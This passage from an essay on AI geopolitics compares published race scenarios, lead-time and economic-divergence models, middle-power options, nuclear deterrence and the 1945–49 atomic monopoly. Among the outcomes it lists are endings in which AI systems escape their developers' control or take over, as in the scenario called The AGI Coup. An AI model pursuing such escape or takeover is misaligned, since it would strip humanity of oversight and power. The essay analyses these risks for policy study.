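3. The country with the best AI also improves fastest, so its advantage grows until it can overpower everyone else.
4. Superpowers see this coming and put state money and state security behind the race.
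5. A superpower that is falling behind realises that time is against it, provided that progress is predictable or that it can see what the leader is doing.

The third step holds even if the leader's head start never gets longer. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. The follower reaches every milestone six months late. But once AI accelerates research, each country makes much more progress in six months than before, so the same delay means a larger gap in ability.

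The paper derives three endings from these steps. In the first, one superpower gains permanent dominance. In the second, the developers lose control of their AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power. In the third, a superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war.

In this model, openness is dangerous because a leader that hides its progress well is less likely to provoke an attack. Pavel and colleagues suggest that in Cold War 2, more transparency could instead reduce the risk that the two powers misread each other. Both may be right, since openness can reassure a rival that is level with the leader but alarm one that is losing.

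If all five steps hold, the race seems unlikely to end well for anyone except perhaps the winner. But the paper assumes the first step without arguing for it, so the absence of a treaty among its three endings is not evidence that a treaty is unlikely. The model is more useful as a warning about what happens without one. In their survey of doctrines, Amadori and colleagues say that international coordination mechanisms are urgently needed.

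The second step is more open to dispute. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the result of fast progress should be easier to forecast than most things because it depends overwhelmingly on access to AI capabilities. That is true only if chips, factories, electricity and the time needed to build and test weapons do not delay the leader for long, because a long delay would give the follower time to catch up or find a defence.

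Another set of stories, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, includes an ending that the three-way model leaves out. Several nations keep similar bargaining power, and none gains a decisive strategic advantage. They eventually agree on a treaty enforced by superintelligent systems whose compliance everyone can verify, so that no nation can take over a large part of the others. This requires rivals to be able to check one another's superintelligence, which is at least as hard as getting it to obey its own developer.

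*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of three dangers and describes the third, losing control of AI altogether, as the least familiar. According to the paper, a state with a decisive advantage could turn the present system of independent states into a hierarchy. But it acknowledges that superintelligence might develop slowly after AGI, which would give states and societies time to adapt.

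The 2025 model covers in less detail a world in which progress stalls before AI can automate AI research. It describes this outcome as harder to predict, because no single factor decides the result, and lists three dangers. Weaker AI might still produce weapons that undermine mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Automation could cause mass unemployment and concentrate power in very few hands. Persuasive AI could manipulate people on a huge scale, which would harm democracies most because they depend on open public debate.

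The model needs a clear distinction between its two cases, and the first of these dangers makes that distinction less clear. The paper defines the stalled case as one in which AI cannot decide a conflict between superpowers, but a weapon that undermines nuclear deterrence could decide one. A superpower might therefore gain a decisive advantage without an intelligence explosion, and its rivals would have the same reason to attack first.

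### The outcomes side by side

The table sorts five sets of scenarios by who ends in control. Major war has its own row because the war stories stop before anyone has won. Sullivan and Feldman describe starting conditions, so the table places each of their worlds under the outcome those conditions seem most likely to lead to. The entries for the Centre for Future Generations refer to its storylines, most of which could end in more than one way. Take-off appears in two rows because people might or might not keep control of the superintelligence it produces.

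| Who ends in control | Pavel and colleagues (2025) | *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* | Centre for Future Generations | Sullivan and Feldman | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | The New '90s (United States); Authoritarian Advantage (China) | One superpower dominates | Possibly Take-off | World Two; possibly World One | None |
| One company or small group | None | None | Big AI, where a few companies control the market | None | Slowdown ending, with a committee of executives and officials |
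| One AI system, or several acting together | The AGI Coup | Loss of control | Possibly Take-off | None | Race ending |
| Two blocs | Cold War 2 | None | Arms Race, if it ends in a stand-off | Possibly World One | None |
| Many powers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads; The Wild Frontier | None | An ending in which more countries and companies develop AI | Worlds Three and Four | None |
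| Nobody, because progress stopped or stalled | The Corked Bottle, in part | Stalled progress, in outline only | Plateau; Diplomacy | Worlds Five to Eight | None |
| Unclear, because of a major war | Mushroom Cloud Computing | A losing superpower attacks | Arms Race, if it ends in conflict | None | None |

No ending appears in all five sets of scenarios. Every set includes a contest between the United States and China, or between superpowers in general, and every set deals with loss of control in some way, even if not as a separate ending. Dominance by one state is almost as common. These themes may be common because writers look for the most dramatic consequences, as RAND's team did deliberately. Readers who know only the best-known stories could therefore mistake them for the main possibilities.

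Rule by a company or a small group gets much less attention. RAND's 2023 paper included a world in which American companies lead, but no company ends up in charge in the 2025 set. The companies in The AGI Coup lose control of what they build. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee matters a great deal, but the story only briefly covers what its members do with their power.

Stable endings with several powers are also rare. In most scenarios with several powers, AI spreads chaotically or before anyone has decided how to live with it. Only RAND's coalition and the treaty in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* create a lasting order, and the coalition depends on keeping its rivals behind. *AI 2040* is unusual in describing a halt that the great powers respect. The war scenarios explain why a war might start but not which laboratories and chip factories would survive it, so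 a reader can't tell whether the race would end or resume.

RAND leaves out scenarios in which AI falls short of expectations, because its team assumes that AGI will arrive. *AI 2027* has no such branch either. A planner who used only these two sets would never consider what to do if progress stalled, even though a stall may be one of the better outcomes for smaller countries.

### What middle powers can do

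A middle power is a state with real influence but no AI developer that can match the leading American or Chinese ones. In most of these scenarios, middle powers wait for others to decide their future. One exception is the Plateau storyline in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the Centre for Future Generations' full scenario text. In that storyline, leading developers run short of useful data and a European company nearly catches up.

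In the four-writer model, middle powers cannot compete in a fast race, and few of them can make a superpower stop. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme by withholding chips or the machines that make them. But the superpower would probably build its own supply chain within a few years, and a threat to withhold supplies gives it a reason to hurry.

Some middle powers also have large nuclear arsenals and could threaten to use them against dangerous AI development. The writers doubt the threat would work, because nobody could say exactly which training run crosses the line and the punishment can't be increased gradually. A leader who has to choose between nuclear war and doing nothing about an ambiguous experiment will probably do nothing, and the superpowers know this.

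The remaining option, called the Vassal's Wager, is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. For the wager to succeed, the patron must reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's independence even though it no longer needs allies. If the patron has an even chance of coming first, and each of the other conditions then has an 80% chance of being met, the ally gets what it hoped for about a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26). These figures are only illustrative, but needing all four conditions can make the wager a poor one even with a trustworthy patron.

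A neutral country would still face most of these risks, however. It would suffer from a runaway AI or a world war as much as an ally would, and it might have even less claim on the winner's goodwill. A fair assessment compares the wager with whatever else the country could do with its influence. The wager's main drawback is what the ally gives up, including the freedom to join other middle powers in pressing both superpowers for an agreement. The ally loses little by backing a patron if such pressure has no chance of success, but if it has some chance, the wager could help bring about the race that the ally fears.

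Europe has the most detailed assessment of its position. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 300 works for *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*. RAND Europe published the report in December 2025, and its writers reissued it in May 2026. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and conclude that Europe is not ready.

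By their figures, which date from 2025 or before, Europe's best models were 6 to 12 months behind the American and Chinese leaders. Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and EU start-ups received 6% of global venture funding for AI. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the French company Mistral's best model scored 75.3%, compared with 85.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus. Europe also pays more for electricity and loses many of its best researchers to American companies.

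The European figures measure the gap well enough, but how much a delay of 6 to 12 months matters depends on which scenario comes true. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is only two months behind in the autumn of 2027, and China considers war. If AI instead improves steadily and spreads through the economy over decades, a country could be a year behind and hardly notice.

Negele and colleagues worry about a world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers". A country that makes AGI could decide which others may use it and on what terms, and so influence how fast their economies grow. They argue that Europe, on its present course, may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign systems and economic and strategic decline. They also see weaknesses in how governments follow the technology. The EU's AI Office has no mandate for defence and started with a budget of €46 million, while the UK's AI Security Institute,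 which covers only one country, started with £100 million.

Negele and colleagues mainly recommend that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparedness for AGI. They would like it within six months, followed by a presentation to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. They do not propose a detailed plan, and the request is modest given their alarming diagnosis. But it suits their finding that nobody in Europe's institutions has a full picture of frontier AI, and governments that disagree about how soon AGI will come could support it.

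Negele and colleagues also describe the different ways other middle powers have already chosen to improve their position. Britain wants to be an "AI maker" and has agreed on £31 billion of investment with American companies. The United Arab Emirates, through its state-backed fund MGX, is one of the main investors in Stargate, an American project to build data centres. Singapore brought AI researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. The Emirates' approach resembles the Vassal's Wager, except that the fund owns a share of the patron's infrastructure. That share would be valuable in an ordinary commercial race, but the Emirates could hardly enforce a contract against a power with a decisive strategic advantage.

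### The case for good-enough AI

Many people think states have options besides joining the race or submitting to its winner. They argue that most states need AI that is good enough for their hospitals, factories, tax offices and armed forces, and that it matters little whether someone else has a better model. In their survey, Amadori and colleagues similarly write that some people will see AI as a standard technological race, in which countries stay competitive for fairly ordinary economic and strategic reasons.

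This view has a good deal of support. Organisations usually take years to change how they work, so the quality of the best available model is often not what limits them. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Negele and colleagues cite, expects AI to add only 1.1% to 1.6% to economic output over ten years, though other forecasters they cite expect growth of well over 10% a year. Negele and colleagues also point out that new weapons have rarely upset a military balance suddenly. Even Pavel and colleagues, whose favourable scenarios depend on an American lead, say that a "fast follower" might get most of the benefits of AI by copying a breakthrough soon after a rival makes it.

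On this view, a middle power should specialise and concentrate on using AI well. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the field as dominated by two powers. When it published *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing performance and China had 15%. The EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope for an advantage in one part of the industry, such as chips, energy, data centres or talent.

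*AI National Security Scenarios*, the result of a workshop run by the think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, supports the emphasis on using AI. It lists economic and military decline through slow or inadequate adoption among the main risks. A country that spent all its money on building a national model and left its hospitals and factories without useful software could still face that decline.

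Good-enough AI must also remain available. *AI geopolitics*, an article from the Italian business school SDA Bocconi, treats access to foreign models as a business risk after the US government blocked Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026. A ministry that rents its AI from an American company could lose it if the US government decides to block it. If the ministry runs a slightly older open model on its own computers, nobody can take that model away, though it still needs chips and may have to wait for the next open model.

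The argument is strongest where a country's needs do not depend on what its rivals have. A model that reads X-rays well still does so after someone else builds a better one. The argument is weaker in cyber defence, where rivals' capabilities matter. The SDA Bocconi article describes Anthropic's Mythos as able to find, and potentially exploit, thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used digital infrastructure. A country whose own AI finds only some of those vulnerabilities remains exposed to an attacker who can find the rest. It therefore needs the newest model to protect its hospitals' networks, even though an older one may be good enough for the hospitals' own work.

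## Could a lead in AI turn into sole control?

A country that settles for good-enough AI is betting that no other power will get far enough ahead to dictate terms to everyone else. Scenarios with a single winner assume the opposite, which requires two things. The leader's advantage must grow, or at least last for some time. The leader must also turn that advantage into power over rivals that have armies, factories and, in several cases, nuclear weapons, which it could fail to do even with a lasting lead.

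### How a few months can become a large gap

The case for a growing lead rests on a feedback loop described in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, in which whoever has the best system improves fastest once AI does the research that improves AI. Even a rival that stays the same number of months behind would then fall further behind in ability.

The faster AI capability grows, the larger the capability gap that a given lead in time produces. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, L months behind, and capability doubles every D months. The leader is then L/D doublings ahead, which makes it 2^(L/D) times as capable as the rival. With a four-month lead, it is twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

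| Rival's lag | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1× | 1.4× | 2× | 4× |
| 4 months | 1.3× | 2× | 4× | 16× |
| 12 months | 2× | 8× | 64× | 4,096× |

The right-hand columns are speculative, but some researchers expect such speeds. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of when an early lead becomes permanent, uses estimates by the researchers Eth and Davidson. They estimate that software progress has recently doubled effective computing power about every six months, counting better algorithms as extra chips. They think it plausible that progress would be three to six times faster if AI automated the research, with a doubling every one to two months. The leader would then have 2.8 to 8 times the effective computing power of a rival three months behind, compared with 1.4 times at the recent pace.

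Eight times the effective computing power does not make a system eight times as good at designing weapons. If every doubling adds roughly the same amount of skill, an eightfold lead adds three of those increments. Nobody knows whether the resulting difference in skill would be as small as that between two good engineers or as large as that between an engineer and a schoolchild.

The formula also implies that the follower reaches the leader's present level L months from now. A leader therefore has to use its advantage quickly. Suppose its AI designs a new weapon that factories need a year to build. When the first weapons are ready, a rival four months behind will already have had an equivalent design for eight months. If its factories are equally good, the rival will have its own weapons four months later.

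### What the formula leaves out

The follower can reduce its lag by copying the leader. Publications, departing employees and the leader's products all reveal something about how a system works, and stealing a model's weights closes the gap completely until the leader's next model. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

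A leader that keeps its best model to itself is harder to copy, because rivals cannot query the model to distil it and may not know what it can do. The leader loses revenue from customers, but a company that uses the model mainly to build the next one may accept this.

If the leader has more computing power, its lead can grow, because a rival with fewer chips progresses more slowly. If the leader's capability doubles every four months and the rival's every five, the ratio between them doubles every 20 months, whatever it was at the start. The United States had five times China's computing performance in CFR's figures, so the formula may understate an American lead that lasts for years. But chips also limit the leader, because its AI researchers can think of experiments much faster than its computers can run them.

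Diminishing returns may matter most, because each doubling of capability makes research faster but the next doubling usually takes more research. If each doubling makes research twice as fast but the next takes 50% more research, and the first takes four months, then the second takes 4 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 3 months and the third 2.25 months. At that rate, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 16 months, which is impossible, so some other limit would have to stop the process. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the intervals are four, six and nine months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. Disagreement about an intelligence explosion can therefore depend on whether the research needed for each doubling grows by a factor of more or less than two.

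When the leader's progress slows, the follower catches up without copying anything. If capability doubles every month during a boom, a rival four months behind trails by a factor of 16. Once the leader hits a limit, the rival reaches the same limit four months later and the gap closes. A short boom therefore helps the leader only if the leader can do something irreversible before the rival catches up.

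The rival may also be on a different path. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other lines of progress, partly because of limits on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policy. CNAS finds that AGI is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an account of the CNAS study, China is investing in robotics and other AI that acts in the physical world, which some researchers see as an alternative route to general intelligence. If they are right, American benchmarks measure the wrong thing, and the rival might be further behind than its lag in months suggests, or might be ahead.

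### Are the leaders pulling away?

Public comparisons don't show the leaders in AI pulling away from the rest, as one would expect if AI were already greatly speeding up its own development. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, puts the American lead over China in frontier models at two to three months, where people had once assumed more than a year. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, also an opinion article, says Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind. Its author adds that the leading company changes regularly, and thinks a laboratory with a fully self-improving model might gain a month or two before others caught up. Companies can hire one another's workers, which would help them catch up.

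This is decent evidence against a strong effect so far, but the formula shows that a follower can get closer in time while falling further behind in ability. A 12-month lag is a twofold gap if ability doubles every year, while a three-month lag is an eightfold gap if it doubles every month. A shrinking lag is therefore reassuring only if progress has not sped up by a larger factor than the lag has shrunk.

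Public comparisons also miss what companies keep private. According to Mint, laboratories are using AI to improve models they have not released, and OpenAI has published 722 manuscripts claiming solutions to 377 open mathematical questions. These results suggest that AI can do some research that used to need experts. They are much weaker evidence about AI research, where ideas need expensive tests, and they don't show whether a rival could soon produce the same results.

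A laboratory can hand much of its work to AI without becoming much faster. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast and people do the other half at their old speed, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it used to, so research runs about 1.8 times as fast. With 80% of the work automated, it runs 3.6 times as fast, and with 99%, more than nine times, so most of the acceleration comes when the last tasks are automated. A modest speed-up today is therefore to be expected whether AI takes over those tasks next year or never does. The share of research that AI does is a poor guide to how close it is to doing research without people, unless one also knows what work remains for them.

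Past leads were lost to rivals under conditions that full automation would end, so I would give them limited weight as evidence about what would happen after full automation.

### When would an economic lead become permanent?

Sytsma starts from the same uncertainty and examines what would happen to the economies of a leader and a follower. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a head start that reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in any useful time without a large outside shock. The advantage is one of resources, and a country can have it without intending to dominate anyone.

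The model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them. All gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means parity.

- The technology gap, x, measures how much better the leader's AI is.
- The deployment gap, z, measures how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI.
- The hardware gap, h, covers chips, data centres and energy.
- The capital gap, k, covers everything else that an economy invests in.

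The income gap is y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z). The leader begins with an advantage that lasts for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. After that, in slightly simplified notation, the gaps change at these rates:

- change in x = a·x + β·z
- change in z = ρ·x + b·z, with a penalty if z is larger than h
- change in h = μ·y + c·h

Both b and c are always negative, because differences in use and hardware tend to close by themselves. The number a is negative if knowledge leaks to the follower faster than the leader can build on it, and positive if AI helps build better AI fast enough to outpace the leaks. Three more numbers describe how one gap affects another: β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, ρ is how much better AI increases its use, and μ is how much of the extra income goes into hardware.

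When a is positive, there is an intelligence explosion, which can drive the two economies apart. They can also diverge when a is negative. With plentiful hardware, this happens whenever β × ρ is larger than a × b. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are both −0.2, which on its own would halve any technology gap in about three and a half years. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so β × ρ is 0.81 while a × b is 0.04, and the leader pulls away because it learns so much from using its systems. In his "scaling wall" example, where progress in AI runs into limits, β × ρ is 0.005 and a × b is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

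Hardware shortages slow the leader down, because it cannot deploy AI systems without chips to run them. One of the examples, a lasting but limited gap, depends on such a shortage. With plentiful hardware, its β × ρ would be 0.08 and its a × b only 0.0225, so the economies would separate. But a rich leader can also buy more chips, use them to run more AI, learn from it and get richer. If it reinvests enough, the shortage holds back only the follower.

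Sytsma ran 4,000 simulated races and counted how many ended, within 20 years, with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's. He chose this threshold as a clear marker. If the leader then spends 10% of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire income to match one year of that spending. About half of the races crossed the threshold, and the gap closed in about a fifth. In the rest, the gap kept growing slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower. These races also count as decisive advantages, though few people would say that a 30% lead in income gives a country sole control.

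A longer head start made the results more extreme but hardly changed how often the economies separated. When capital could move quickly, 46% of races with a three-month head start crossed the threshold, as did 62% of those with a 24-month head start. The share in which the gap closed stayed at around 20%.

The "about half" figure depends on the values Sytsma chose for a and should not be read as a probability. Sytsma drew a evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the races, or roughly 2,500, included an intelligence explosion from the start. Of those, 1,942 crossed the threshold, or nearly four in five. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about one in eighteen. The study does not show how likely self-improving AI is. Someone who thinks it is unlikely should expect a result close to one in eighteen, and someone who is sure of it should expect one close to four in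 five.

Even the one-in-eighteen figure depends on generous assumptions. Sytsma had no data for β and ρ, so the simulations drew both uniformly from between 0 and 1. Their product then averages 0.25, more than twice the largest value a × b can take when a and b are both negative. The upper limit for a is also debatable. It comes from an estimate of how much faster the leader would progress, but the model multiplies a by the technology gap. The result matches the estimate only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the simulated leader accelerates more than the estimate supports. Sytsma acknowledges in a note that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, some of the endless growth would turn into a large but finite gap.

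The study is more useful for what it implies about timing and causes. The hundredfold gaps took about ten years to develop on average with an intelligence explosion, and longer without one. Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A strong denial policy, which cuts off advanced chips and slows the growth of the leader's hardware, kept the gap below a hundredfold in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one.

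Throughout the model, AI can replace all human labour and always obeys its owners, and there are no alliances or wars. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can compel others by force.

### From better AI to power over others

CNAS addresses the step that Sytsma leaves open. Its study assumes that AGI is close or already exists, and concludes that neither the United States nor China would automatically dominate by building it. To turn AGI into dominance, its owner would have to find worthwhile tasks that it does at a lower cost than the alternatives, and CNAS says this could sometimes fail.

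The study names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth and productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and the political effects of the other four. Not all of them help the leader, since a country whose AI escapes its control may lose power because it was first. Political effects can also strengthen or weaken a country. In RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario, for example, unemployment and unrest weaken the United States.

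Growth depends on more than intelligence. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, a writer on education and AI, argues that people who worry about the race treat models as decisive and overlook factories, energy, minerals and alliances. He asks how a marginal lead in models would become military domination. According to The Cipher Brief, China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. A better drone design is most useful to whoever can build a million drones. The United States could easily lead in models while China leads in using good models to produce goods.

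In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his *Situational Awareness* series, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics. That would automate physical labour and let the leading side's economy grow by tens of percent a year, so that within a decade at most it would dwarf the others. The argument is sound if robots can quickly build more robots and power stations. But it also requires the lead to last for years, while a follower a few months behind builds robots too, possibly from a larger industrial base.

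The economist Jason Furman doubts that anyone can win the race. In an interview published in September, the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he said that it has no finish line, only constant racing. He also makes the case for good-enough AI, comparing frontier models to cars that can do 500 miles an hour when most drivers would be content with 100. He does not expect the leading company to capture the whole market the way Google did in search and Meta did in social networks. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but a ChatGPT user loses nothing when a friend uses Claude, and switching between them is fairly easy.

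This is a good argument against expecting one company to own the AI economy. It also weakens the reinvestment loop in Sytsma's model, because customers who can switch will push prices down and leave the leader less money for chips. But the comparison with cars is imperfect, because a better AI system may help its makers design the next one, which a faster car doesn't do.

Furman also makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best system "just may not work" and a country's strength depends on how it compares with its rivals. That exception covers most of what people fear about a single dominant power, so his argument depends more on his view that knowledge will spread and leave at most a small lasting edge than on the absence of a finish line. Even a small edge in hacking could do great harm if its owner used it at the right moment.

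A company would find it harder than a state to take sole control. CFR thinks that laboratories with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or make new weapons to seize power. It also describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, while American forces went on using its model in operations in Iran. The government could punish the company but evidently found its product hard to do without. Shifts in that balance as the product improves are a better guide to the chances of corporate rule than any benchmark. CFR has little doubt that the Communist Party is in charge in China.

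### What AI would have to do to defeat nuclear retaliation

Even a leader in AI with a vast economy and superb hackers cannot safely give orders to a country that can destroy its cities. A nuclear state that suffers a first strike can retaliate if some of its weapons survive, the order to fire reaches them, and the warheads get through to their targets. To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to stop every weapon at one of these steps, and AI might help at each of them.

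AI could combine data from satellites, microphones and other sensors to find submarines and mobile missile launchers. The attacker would then have to destroy them all at nearly the same time, since any that survived the first strike could fire. AI might also break into the networks that carry launch orders, but governments prepared long ago for the loss of their communications. British submarine commanders, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain has been destroyed. AI could also guide interceptors toward incoming warheads, though the attacker would first have to build thousands of interceptors without alarming the other side.

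An attacker would need extremely reliable defenses to stop every warhead launched in retaliation. Suppose the defender launches 200 warheads and each has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The attacker should expect two nuclear explosions on its territory, and has only about a 13% chance of stopping every warhead (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). For a 90% chance of stopping them all, each warhead's chance of getting through must be no more than about 1 in 1,900. If the attacker destroys 180 of the warheads before launch, that limit rises to about 1 in 190 for each of the remaining 20.

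In reality the failures would be correlated. A method that finds one submarine may find every submarine of that type, which helps the attacker, but a decoy that gets past one interceptor may get past them all. The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real enemy. Its AI may calculate a 99.9% chance of success, and leaders would have to decide whether to risk several cities on a calculation they cannot check. A leader with a good life and a growing economy has little reason to take that risk.

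Aschenbrenner expects AI to overcome these obstacles. He writes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, producing impenetrable missile defences and hacking that cripples much of an enemy's force. Taken at face value, his figure means progress at ten times the normal speed or somewhat more. At ten times, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary military progress, and a one-year lead equals ten years. A lead of two and a half years has seldom let one great power disarm another. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if progress were much faster than that, or if a single invention undid deterrence all at once.

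Specialists disagree about both the direction and the size of the effect. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection published with RAND, includes a debate over whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities into more hands. The second possibility would bring the world closer to RAND's Wild Frontier scenario than to rule by one power.

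But deterrence also has limits. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but not to stop its companies from losing customers or its allies from buying someone else's AI. A leader might therefore leave its rival's missiles alone and gradually take over markets, alliances and communications, without ever giving the rival enough reason to start a nuclear war. The rival would lose most of its influence but remain independent. The leader would be dominant in the everyday sense but would not be a singleton, because it still could not remove the greatest threat to its supremacy.

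### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States had sole possession of a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, for 49 months, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. During that time, no other state could answer an atomic attack in kind.

The United States gained less from its nuclear monopoly than one might expect. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The United States supplied the city by air and kept its position there, but it did not force the Soviet Union to give up anything important elsewhere.

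One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. Its stockpile grew from about 9 in 1946 to 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In the early years, specialist teams needed days to assemble a single weapon, and the air force had few aircraft that could carry one. A handful of bombs would have killed a great many people without stopping the Soviet army from marching west. According to a Hoover Institution working paper (2026) that compares today's AI races with the nuclear age, NATO later built limited nuclear war into its plans because Soviet conventional forces were much larger. The United States and its allies needed the bomb to offset their weakness on the ground, which left them less able to use it to dictate terms.

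Copying helped end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A leader that overestimates its lead by several years may miss its chance to use that lead while waiting for a better moment.

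The lead-time formula fits this episode surprisingly well. The American stockpile doubled about every eight and a half months between 1946 and 1949, so a lag of 49 months implies a ratio of about 54 to one. In 1950 the United States had about 300 weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps five, a ratio of 60 to one. Yet the monopoly was over. A ratio can mislead when a small number of weapons is enough to deter, and even a few bombs on American or allied cities would have done terrible damage.

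The comparison fails in several respects, and some of the differences favour a leader in AI. An atomic bomb cannot help design the next bomb, as an AI system might help design its successor. A bomb can only destroy or threaten to destroy, so it is a poor tool for controlling a country, whereas AI could watch people, persuade them and run their factories. Copies of a finished AI system take hours to make if the chips are available, so an AI leader would not have to wait three years for a useful arsenal. The leader might also keep its achievement secret, which was hardly possible after Hiroshima. A different government might also have used the nuclear monopoly more ruthlessly than Truman's did.

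Other differences favour the followers. Software is easier to steal than plutonium, and The Cipher Brief argues that AI has no single threshold like a first nuclear test, so a rival that is behind still has a usable system. A lag of two or three months is also much shorter than the Soviet Union's four-year lag. Above all, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945 with which to resist the United States. Today China has hundreds and Russia has thousands, and both would still have them if an American laboratory announced superintelligence.

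## How would other powers respond to a leader?

Before the leader finished its work, a losing power could race harder, sabotage the leader's project, attack it openly or try to negotiate a deal. A scenario in which rivals do nothing is therefore incomplete.

How other powers respond will depend partly on timing. CNAS divides the contest into four phases, in which the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, or both do. The temptation to use force is probably greatest when one country is on the cusp, because an attack could still prevent the breakthrough. But CNAS warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody outside can observe it. A government could then attack a project that was years from success, or wait until it was too late to prevent the breakthrough.

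### What a losing rival can do

Racing harder carries the least immediate risk. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2026, Chan described how Chinese laboratories get more out of their limited supply of chips. Some of their models use only part of the network for each fragment of text. DeepSeek has also developed a way for a model to refer back to earlier text with less computation, and other Chinese laboratories have adopted it. But if the laboratories publish their methods, the leader, which has more chips, can use them too.

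A rival could use sabotage to slow the leader without declaring war. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. It delayed Iran's programme but did not end it. Open attacks have a mixed record as well. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger, secret weapons programme. Unlike the United States and China, neither Iran nor Iraq could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

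A preventive attack aims to stop a threat before it fully develops. Suppose China's leaders see a 40% chance that the United States will gain lasting control over them. They think a limited strike on American data centres would cut this to 20%, but with a 15% chance of starting a nuclear war. Attacking would then make sense only if they considered nuclear war less than 1.3 times as bad as lasting American control (0.20 ÷ 0.15), and almost any leader would think it worse than that. But if they saw a 90% chance of American control, and a strike would cut this to 10% with a 5% risk of nuclear war, attacking could make sense even if they thought nuclear war nearly 16 times as bad (0.80 ÷ 0.05).

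These are the leaders' estimates, which can be wrong. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A disarming first strike may be technically impossible, but a government that expects one could still attack to prevent it. Mueller lists three ways the leader can avert such attacks: protecting its facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, threatening retaliation, or making peace more attractive by being open or sharing technology. These methods can conflict. Hiding a data centre protects it but gives a rival less reason to believe reassurances about what is inside. Threats of retaliation do little to stop sabotage that nobody can trace.

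Bargaining avoids these dangers, but a rival that is falling behind must be able to believe the leader's promises. The leader could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, then break that promise after the breakthrough, when the rival can no longer punish it. The rival therefore has the most to gain from a deal while it can still catch up or do serious damage, but the leader has the least reason to hurry then, unless it also fears losing control of its AI. The negotiated slowdown in *AI 2040* depends on both sides seeing enough danger in time.

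### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer.

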